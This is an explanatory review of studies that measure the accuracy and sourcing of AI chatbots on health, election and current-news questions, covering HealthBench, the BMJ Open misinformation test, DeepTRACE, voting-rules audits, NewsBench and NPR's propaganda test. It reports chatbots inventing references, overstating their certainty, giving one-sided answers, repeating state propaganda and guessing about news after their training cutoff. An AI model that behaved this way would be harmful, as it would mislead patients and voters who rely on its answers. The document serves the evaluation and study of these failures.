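Agnoli and colleagues could also score accuracy, because their questions came from HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark of medical cases in Chinese, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might earn 7 points for explaining that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one.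 A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

In a sample of 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, Agnoli and colleagues found that the grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another.

A less obvious weakness of the scoring rule is that an answer containing a dangerous mistake can outscore a correct one. An invented rubric for the honey question might give 10 points for saying to wait until 12 months, 5 for explaining infant botulism and 5 for listing the symptoms that need urgent care, and deduct 8 for saying that baking makes honey safe. A correct answer that only says to wait would score 10 out of 20, or 50%. An answer that earns all 20 points but also says that baking makes honey safe would score 12 out of 20,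 or 60%. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring "compensatory" and instead uses a threshold, which requires an answer to meet enough criteria together.

Google's overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, with 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even on the accuracy criteria, 89% of the lost points came from missing content rather than false statements. The completeness score is probably a little unfair, because the overviews average 283 words and the physicians wrote the rubrics with somewhat longer chatbot replies in mind.

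HealthBench has a general criterion that an answer should contain no factually incorrect information, and 93.4% of the overviews graded on it passed. But for 2,065 questions, physicians also listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for those questions, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. Asking a judge model whether an answer contains any errors seems to be a poor way to find the dangerous ones.

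Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's citations supported it and its scores for accuracy and completeness, either combined or separately. Overviews without sources scored about the same as those with them (40.4% and 39.2%). The researchers suggest that Gemini, the model behind the overviews, may answer largely from what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and then look for matching pages. They could not tell which, because that would require running the same model with search off.

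Random noise is another reason to expect a weak relationship, since it can hide a real one. Each overview had only about four statements that the researchers could check, and the judge was wrong about roughly one in five, so the support score for any single overview is very noisy.

HealthBench does not check an answer's citations. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, also criticizes HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the hierarchy of medical evidence. Physicians chose what HealthBench rewards and by how much, but the benchmark does not record whether a criterion rests on a national guideline or on one doctor's judgement. *GAPS* instead builds its criteria automatically from guidelines, which makes them easier to trace but leaves out questions that no guideline covers.

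OpenAI introduced a harder version, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians, with internet access and unlimited time | 43.7 |
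| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Most of the models did at least as well as the physicians. About a third of the conversations came from physicians who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have made the test harder for the models than for the doctors. But a points system gives higher scores to comprehensive answers, which a busy doctor may see no need to write.

GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher with the clinical workspace than without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists the original GPT-5 at 46.2, only about 2 points below GPT-5.4 alone. The product around a model can evidently matter more than the model's version. However, OpenAI built both the benchmark and the workspace, so some of the gain may come from designing one with the other in mind.

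### The BMJ Open test of five chatbots

The best-known recent warning about medical chatbots comes from Tiller, Marcon and colleagues (2026). For *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*, they asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025, with ten questions each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, using criteria set in advance.

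BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the publisher's press release, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional advice. The experts also looked for false balance, where an answer presents unscientific claims as equal to research.

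The experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, with 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly problematic. The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. Their answers nearly always sounded certain, and they refused only two of the 250 questions. Their references had a median completeness score of 40%, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list.

All of these results describe older models. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists them as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. All five date from before 2025, and ChatGPT 3.5 dates from November 2022.

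The press release's widely quoted claim that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic also needs correcting. It would mean that Grok gave 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers from all five chatbots, far more than the paper's statistics imply. beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), an extract from an article in The Conversation, reports instead that 58% of Grok's answers had some problem, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. This version fits the other numbers.

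Tiller and colleagues designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation or unsafe advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common such answers are. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a discussion of AI and health misinformation, also notes that the method limits what the test can show about routine use. The figure of 49.6% is therefore not an estimate of how often people get bad health advice from a chatbot.

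The objection only partly holds, because people do ask many of these questions. Hedrih quotes "Is the carnivore diet healthy?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?", and neither is a trick question. Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots on patients' requests for medical advice and still found many problems. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* (2026) reports that the share of problematic answers in that test ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 13%. The test included GPT-4o, so it too describes an earlier generation of chatbots.

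Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, which usually had one correct answer, produced the other nine. If the test had equal numbers of each type, 32% of answers to open-ended questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed ones. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something harmful, and a request for the best supplements implies that some are worth taking. Multiple-choice benchmarks would miss most such answers.

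### Invented references

In science, especially medical research, a citation can fail in three ways. The reference may not exist, it may exist but not support the claim, or it may support a narrower claim than the one in the answer. Catching each failure requires a different check.

Invented references come mostly from models that answer without searching. These models write references as they write any other text, by producing words that are likely to come next, so they can combine a plausible author, journal and title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. This is the easiest of the three failures to catch, because looking up the reference in a database is enough to expose it.

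Newer models still fabricate references. The rosacea study tested three chatbots on questions about the skin condition and measured the share of their references that were fabricated. The rate ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. A chatbot that rarely gives references has fewer chances to invent one, so a fabrication rate is hard to interpret without the number of references given.

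A reference can also be partly wrong. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* (2026) checked the citations models gave to support their answers on a specialist training exam. In one setup of GPT-5, about 62% of citations to journal articles were fully correct, compared with 36% of citations to books. Databases list each journal article with a title and an identifying number, and later papers repeat these details in their reference lists. A model has probably seen a book's chapters and page numbers much less often in training.

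Web search should prevent most invented references, because the assistant can copy the details of a page it has just found. In the SourceCheckup tests, the model with search stopped producing false web addresses, but it still made many statements that its sources did not support.

### Real references that do not support the claim

Detecting a real but irrelevant reference takes more work, because someone has to read the page and compare it with the claim. *DeepTRACE* makes this comparison for every pair of statement and source. It fills in two grids, with statements as rows and sources as columns. One grid marks which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the other marks which sources support it. Comparing the grids shows whether a claim has no support or is supported by a source that the answer doesn't cite for it.

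In the paper's example, an answer makes six relevant statements and lists five sources. Five of the statements have support somewhere in the list, so 17% are unsupported, and the usual measure would rate the answer 83% grounded. But only four of its seven citations lead to a page that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 57%. Of the ten cases where a listed source supports a statement, the answer cites four, so its "citation thoroughness" is 40%.

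The researchers asked nine systems 303 questions, with results as of August 2025. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine supplied 135 of the questions, including one about the main models used in computational hydrology. The other 168 were about public debates. Five of the systems were "deep research" tools or similar modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report. The table compares these with GPT-5's ordinary web search.

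| | Sources listed | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 58.9% | 31.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
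| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

Listing more sources did not bring better support. You.com listed 57 sources per report, three times as many as GPT-5's deep research mode, but its share of relevant statements without support was six times as large. The two GPT-5 rows also differ greatly, which fits the results in HealthBench Professional, where the setup around a model mattered more than its version.

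Some of these figures look unreliable, and the order of the systems is more believable than the exact rates. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations. If 58% of citations were accurate, three or four per report must have led to a page that supported the statement. But an unsupported rate of 97.5% would leave much less than one supported relevant statement per report. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to introductions and other text that the judge model classed as irrelevant. GPT-5's deep research mode scored exactly 87.5% on three separate measures and had an unsupported rate of exactly 12.5%, which is an odd coincidence. The judge model's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 in 100 checks).

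*DeepTRACE* reports its main results for all questions combined, so it cannot show whether answers about science did better or worse than answers about public debates. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), a later evaluation of deep research tools, warns that working links to relevant pages can still hide factual failures and may give readers a false sense of trust.

### Findings stated too broadly

An answer can mislead even when it cites a real study that partly supports its claim. Suppose a trial of 120 men over 60 finds that a drug lowered their blood pressure slightly over eight weeks. An assistant cites the trial and writes, "This drug lowers blood pressure." The answer omits the patients' age and sex, the size of the effect and the length of the trial, so a younger woman might think the finding applies to her.

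Groundedness scores may miss this failure. A judge model that reads a short passage about the trial will find that the drug did lower blood pressure and may well label the claim as supported. To catch the problem, the judge would have to check whether the claim goes beyond the evidence. *When fluency outpaces provenance* suggests checking the study's design, date and population, and whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose.

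*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, and part of its scoring compares their certainty with that of a published review. Medical reviews often grade the certainty of a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. An answer loses three points if its certainty is more than one level above the review's, or if it presents the effect as proven. On this scale, an answer that treated low-certainty evidence as high would lose the points, but one that treated it as moderate would not. The published criteria are still the author's drafts, and physicians have not finished reviewing them.

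A confident tone makes the problem worse. The chatbots in the BMJ Open test gave few caveats even on nutrition, where much of the evidence is uncertain. Deep research tools seem to be less overconfident. *DeepTRACE* counts an answer as overconfident if it is worded with complete certainty and gives only one side of a debate. Fewer than 20% of each deep research tool's answers met that definition.

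However, the same tools gave only one side in between 54.7% and 94.8% of their answers to debate questions. One of these questions asks why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. An answer that only lists reasons could cite a sound study for each and still misrepresent the research as a whole. Copilot had the highest share of one-sided answers but no overconfident ones, so hedged language is a poor sign that an assistant has weighed the evidence.

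### Whether less-studied topics fare worse

If a large literature helps chatbots answer accurately, they should do worse on topics with a small one, even within a single field. The BMJ Open test seems to support this. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were problematic, according to The Conversation's article. Since half of all the answers were problematic, the rate for stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance must have averaged about two-thirds. The article's explanation is that vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research, while rigorous evidence on nutrition and sport is thinner and online advice conflicts.

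The amount of research is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nutrition did worst of the five, even though scientists have published an enormous amount about it. It may differ from the others because there is so much contradictory advice about it online, much of it from people with something to sell.

The questions also differed between subjects. "Are hepatitis B vaccines effective?" has a settled answer, whereas "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" requires a prediction. With only ten questions per subject, two or three awkward ones could change the result substantially, and asking five chatbots the same ten questions does little to reduce this problem.

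Studies of invented references provide tentative evidence of the same pattern. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. The models invented more references on some topics than on others. But one expert had chosen the topics without sorting them by how much research existed, so the researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

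The models in that study also worked without web search. A model without search should do worse on obscure topics, because its training data included fewer papers about them. With search, the result depends on whether the assistant can find the few papers that exist, and a handful of relevant papers may be easier to use well than thousands with conflicting findings. A proper test would choose topics by the number of published papers, ask the same kinds of question about each, and run every question with and without search.

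## Politics and elections

Political information is often less stable than advice about honey for babies, which is the same in Ohio and Arizona and has not changed since last year. Voting rules vary by state and change between elections, people dispute claims because their values differ, and some governments spread stories about invented events to mislead. Each of these problems needs its own test of whether an answer is correct and its sources are good.

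| Kind of question | Example | Correct answer | Good source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fact | How long do I have to fix a mismatched signature on my Arizona ballot? | Up to date, right for the voter's state and complete enough to act on | The office that runs the election |
| Contested claim | Do voter ID laws protect democracy? | Corrects any false facts and treats opposing values fairly | Official records, court rulings, research and fact-checks |
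| Propaganda narrative | Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery? (Russia shelled it.) | Challenges the false premise at the start | Independent reporting on the event; state media only for what the government claims |

### Voting rules

Official sites are the best source for voting rules because the office that publishes a deadline also administers it, as States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out. But chatbots can cite these sites and still get the rules wrong.

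The most detailed evidence comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation and extremism. The researchers wrote 15 procedural questions and five leading questions about each of ten US states. In June 2026 they put every question to six models with web search on, once in English and once in Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Analysts compared the 1,800 procedural answers with reference answers compiled from official sources.

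| Procedural answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Correct but incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or wrong | 12% | 18% |

An incomplete answer could still cost someone their vote, for example by leaving out a step without which officials would reject the ballot.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, with 89% of its answers correct and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. The other four models scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered 150 questions, which is too few to rank scores this close.

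Many errors involved rules that had recently changed. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 elections to fix a mismatched signature, but every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. For Minnesota, models often gave the old rule that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although a 2024 law lets any adult US citizen serve as a witness.

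Citing official sites did not guarantee a better answer. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate models. An official site may still have last year's rules online. Answers without citations were much worse, and only a third of them were complete.

The wording of the question also mattered. Utah asks voters to put four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check.

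All six models did worse in Spanish. The share of correct and complete answers fell by 7 points for GPT-5.5 and by more than 20 for Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute about 64% of the overall drop to omissions, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. Less searching may be part of the cause. On the leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones.

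Some of the gap between the English and Spanish answers may come from differences in the questions. The English question about voting by mail in Michigan also asked whether voters must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version left this out. A chatbot is more likely to give a detail when asked for it, so the two versions were not a fair comparison.

The overall error rates may not be typical of the whole country, because the researchers favoured states with recent changes and disputes. They also asked each question only once and accessed five of the six models through APIs instead of the public apps.

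States United found fewer errors with a narrower set of questions. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers contained a factual error. In a second round in early 2026, none did. Google's result is partly an artefact, because during the test it began replacing many written answers with lists of links, which contain no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's answers were often incomplete, and 88.9% of its lists of candidates for governor omitted at least one candidate.

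Later results were less encouraging. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a study of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about the date. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, and ChatGPT about one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

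Some alarming error rates include missing answers. In a Washington Post test of AI voter guides, chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address 48% of the time. When they did give a district, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 11% of all attempts produced a wrong district. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports the result as a "nearly 48-percent error rate". The distinction matters because voters know to look elsewhere when they get no district, but may not realize they need to when they get the wrong one.

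### Contested claims

The accuracy of some contested claims depends on a definition. During the 2024 UK election campaign, the Labour Party said that 7.5 million people were on NHS England waiting lists. The fact-checker Full Fact pointed out that 7.5 million was the number of cases, and that about 6.3 million people were waiting, some for more than one treatment. Perplexity called Labour's claim accurate, and a BBC article had earlier presented the figures similarly.

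The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested 2024 systems and is now mainly of historical interest. Its 100 questions covered voting information and claims that fact-checkers had examined in almost equal numbers, with seven more on policy. ChatGPT-4o answered 78% correctly and Perplexity 83%, while Google's Gemini declined to answer 90%. Two years later, Gemini was the second most accurate model on US voting rules.

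Answers from newer models usually reject well-known false claims about elections. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote five leading questions for each state, on subjects such as hacked voting machines and votes by noncitizens. In English, 91% of the answers refuted the false claim and 1% endorsed it. In Spanish, 89% refuted it and 2% endorsed it. Fact-checkers and journalists have covered many of these claims for years, so the result may not extend to new or obscure ones.

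The scoring treats refutation as the goal, which doesn't suit every question. Five of the six models failed to refute a question about "ballot harvesting" (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. One of the two questions on this subject starts from a real case of illegal ballot collection in 2018, and the other asks how many other elections it could have influenced without anyone knowing. Neither contains a simple falsehood, so the best answer might be to confirm the 2018 case and say there is no evidence of others.

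### Forum AI's 90% figure

*Introducing NewsBench*, from the AI evaluation startup Forum AI, reports that chatbot answers about the 2026 midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, such as a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Forum AI put 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Judge models then checked the 12,542 answers for factual errors, political bias and poor sources.

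An answer can fail one of these tests and pass the others:

- **Accuracy:** Gemini said that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.
- **Bias:** Given the statements that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it, ChatGPT agreed with each in turn. Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without taking a side.
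- **Sources:** Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. The source is a strange choice even if the answer is right.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. At least 54% of election answers must therefore have passed the accuracy test and failed on bias or sources. The 90% figure thus covers more than false answers, although Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* (2026), a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, says that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time".

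It isn't clear why so many failed on those grounds, because Forum AI's announcement does not give separate bias and source rates for election answers. Across all subjects, about 30% of answers contained an error, almost a quarter failed on bias and about 15% cited state-controlled media. Even if no answer had more than one of these faults, only about 70% would have failed. Either election answers were much more biased or worse sourced than the rest, or the 90% includes other kinds of poor source.

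Judge models' mistakes also accumulate when several tests are combined. Forum AI reports that its judge models agreed with its experts 86% of the time. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of flawless answers on each of three tests, and these mistakes were independent, about 14% of flawless answers would fail at least one test.

Accuracy differed greatly between chatbots. About 9% of ChatGPT's answers on all subjects contained an error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. ChatGPT's model also came first in the voting-rules test and Gemini second, with Claude and Grok well behind and close together. This agreement makes the order more believable, since the two studies used different questions and scoring methods. Claude had the best average source quality in Forum AI's test despite its many errors.

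Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* (2026) reports errors in 44% of chatbot answers about breaking news, compared with 26% of answers on subjects that change little.

In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A perceived slant does not prove that an answer is wrong, because an accurate answer may favour one side's position.

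Anthropic told Bloomberg that it would welcome the chance to review Forum AI's data and that it trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not comment. Statement also printed long replies to the study, but the chatbots wrote them, so they are not the companies' positions.

### Propaganda narratives

Chatbots did better on false stories spread by foreign governments. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sites, on 15 such stories from Russia, China and Iran that had appeared since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

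NPR checked whether each chatbot answer challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately at some point and reached the right conclusion. It classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

An answer can mislead people who stop reading before they reach its caveats. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

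To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only responses that did not challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. This standard was lenient toward the search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass even if the reader never opened it. The chatbots still failed less often.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered. Bing showed summaries for fewer than 15 of the 30 questions, so its result is based on a small sample.

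Google objected that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and said that such questions are rare. They probably are, so the results are weak evidence about everyday searches. But people who have just seen a false story may well ask why the event happened, and half of the test questions were of this kind.

NewsGuard's own audits, which test each false claim in three user roles, had found worse results. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Because the tools, claims and roles differ, these figures don't show whether chatbots have since improved.

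NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded. This is consistent with Wack's finding but does not prove that the sources caused the failures, since those stories may also have had little reliable coverage.

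### Why the results differ so much

A made-up example shows how one answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone asks why officials in an Arizona county threw out 4,000 mail ballots. The chatbot replies that they did not, and that they set aside 400 ballots with mismatched signatures. It adds that those voters have five business days after the election to fix the problem, and it cites the county, the Associated Press and Global Times. The answer makes ten factual claims, and only the deadline is wrong.

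| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Propaganda test by NPR and NewsGuard | Pass: it rejects the false story at once and reaches the right conclusion |
| Leading questions by de la Fuente and colleagues | Pass: it refutes the claim |
| Procedural questions by de la Fuente and colleagues | Fail: the deadline is outdated |
| Forum AI | Fail: it has a factual error and cites a state-controlled outlet |
| Share of claims that are true | 90% |

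Long answers are especially likely to fail a test that allows no errors. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is wrong. NPR judged the central claims rather than every sentence, so minor errors had little effect on its results.

The choice of questions matters too. Fact-checkers had already examined all 15 propaganda stories, whereas Forum AI's prompts included breaking news that perhaps nobody had checked yet.

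The studies also used different standards of comparison. NPR compared the chatbots with search engines, which people might otherwise use, while Forum AI and the test of voting rules compared them with an ideal answer. A chatbot can fall well short of the ideal and still be as useful as a search. In an AI Security Institute experiment, for example, UK voters who used chatbots gained about as much knowledge as those who used search.

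### Which news outlets assistants cite

News sites may influence political answers even when they supply a small share of the citations. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined about 24,000 conversations that real users had with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in spring 2025. News outlets accounted for 9% of the 366,087 citations.

| News citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
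|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| To high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Concentration (Gini index) | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models relied heavily on two news agencies, Reuters (22.8% of their news citations) and the Associated Press (12.2%). Many newspapers and websites republish agency reports, so citing more outlets would not necessarily have given readers more independent reporting.

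The Gini index measures how unequally an assistant spreads its citations across outlets, from 0 if every cited outlet gets the same number to nearly 1 if one outlet gets almost all of them. It can rise when an assistant uses more outlets. For example, the index is 0 if an assistant cites three outlets ten times each, but 0.41 if it also cites three others once each. This is why Perplexity, which cited 1,430 outlets, many of them only once or twice, scores higher than Google, which cited 881. The share of citations that go to the top 20 outlets is easier to interpret.

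Yang measured each outlet's political leaning by how often registered Democrats and Republicans in the US shared it on Twitter. Outlets that Democrats shared much more often counted as left-leaning, and those that Republicans shared much more often counted as right-leaning. The rest counted as centre and made up between 73% and 85% of each company's news citations.

Yang describes the results as a pronounced liberal bias, because left-leaning outlets far outnumbered right-leaning ones. The size of that bias depends on how outlets are classified. The New York Times and CNN count as centre, though many conservatives would disagree. But Spain's El País, France's Le Monde and the Russian news site RBC count as left-leaning because of who shares them in the United States. These three made up about a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations.

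Conservative critics quoted by Fox News say that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media. Another possibility is that assistants favour reliable outlets and that fewer right-leaning outlets have good reliability ratings. The ratings cannot settle this argument, because critics can say that the ratings are biased too. An assistant that avoids conservative outlets is following good practice if those outlets really do publish more errors, but it only appears to be choosing for quality if raters mark them down for their politics.

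An outlet's political leaning can also directly affect its reliability rating, because Media Bias/Fact Check marks outlets down for one-sidedness. Yang's quality scores combine that website's ratings with NewsGuard's and three other lists, while the leaning scores depend only on who shares links to an outlet. The raters' opinions therefore affect the quality scores but not the leaning scores.

Yang also analysed leaning and quality separately. A more useful test would compare outlets with the same quality score, to see whether assistants cite the right-leaning ones less often. If they do, reliability ratings can't fully explain the imbalance. Researchers could test the ratings by asking politically mixed panels to check individual articles without seeing the outlets' names.

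In 1,534 comparisons where users chose between two assistant answers that both cited news outlets, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets had a significant effect on their choice. Users tended to prefer the longer answer.

### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence concerns the United States, but *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 countries. During 2025, the researchers asked eight free chatbots to briefly describe two sensitive topics per country, in English and local languages. Experts then scored the descriptions from 1 to 5 for factuality, neutrality, balance and tone.

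Brazil and Egypt scored highest for factuality, at 4.38, while Mexico, Romania and Colombia scored between 3.75 and 3.81. Balance was lowest for Peru (3.38), followed by France and India (both 3.50). The descriptions were usually calm and broadly correct but short on detail. For example, the chatbots described low spending and staff shortages in Romanian healthcare but largely left out the hospital fires and corruption cases that dominate the debate there.

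Dragomir and colleagues suggest that chatbots do better on countries with more documentation that is easy to find, especially in English. Egypt fits this explanation. Its press is restricted, but international organisations have documented the persecution of LGBTQ+ people there for decades, and several chatbots described it in detail.

The differences between countries are uncertain, because each country had its own topics. The UK's were the National Health Service and immigration, while Mexico's were judicial reform and sexual diversity. Each published country average is consistent with just 16 scores, one for each chatbot on each topic. With so few scores, one strict expert could account for much of the gap between two countries.

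Grok had the highest overall average in this study but the highest error rate in Forum AI's. The two studies used different versions of Grok and different tests. An expert could give a well-written paragraph with one wrong date 4 out of 5, but it would fail Forum AI's accuracy test.

AI companies may also prepare more carefully for some elections than for others. OpenAI announced live vote counts for the United States and Brazil in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The newsletter Anchor Change reports that the UK think tank Demos found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions about three constituencies in the 2026 Scottish election. The errors included wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed ID. The newsletter suggests that the companies gave Scotland a low priority. But Demos asked about particular constituencies, so the rate could also be high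 because the web contains little about local candidates.

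## Current news across languages and regions

Questions about same-day news test retrieval much more than memory. Each model has a training cutoff, after which its developer added no new text, and people keep using the model for months or years afterwards. A correct answer about this morning's news must therefore come from a page the assistant finds or from a good guess.

Without web search, some models guess about recent news, while others mostly decline to answer. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, asked chatbots about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search off. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has a training cutoff of May 2024, yet it attempted an answer for 72% of the stories after that date, and 69% of those answers were inaccurate. For example, it reported that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates in June 2024, but the bank had cut them. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted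 an answer for only 7% of the stories after its own cutoff.

### Two weeks of BBC stories

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with search turned on for 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they took the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Turkish, and Afrique, which publishes in French for Africa. Local journalists write the non-English services' stories rather than translating them from English. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, in that service's language, about details such as a figure, a date or a place. The wrong options were close to the correct answer, such as a similar number. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions.

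This table gives the percentage of correct answers. GPT-4o mini is an older and smaller model, included for comparison.

| | US & Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
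| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
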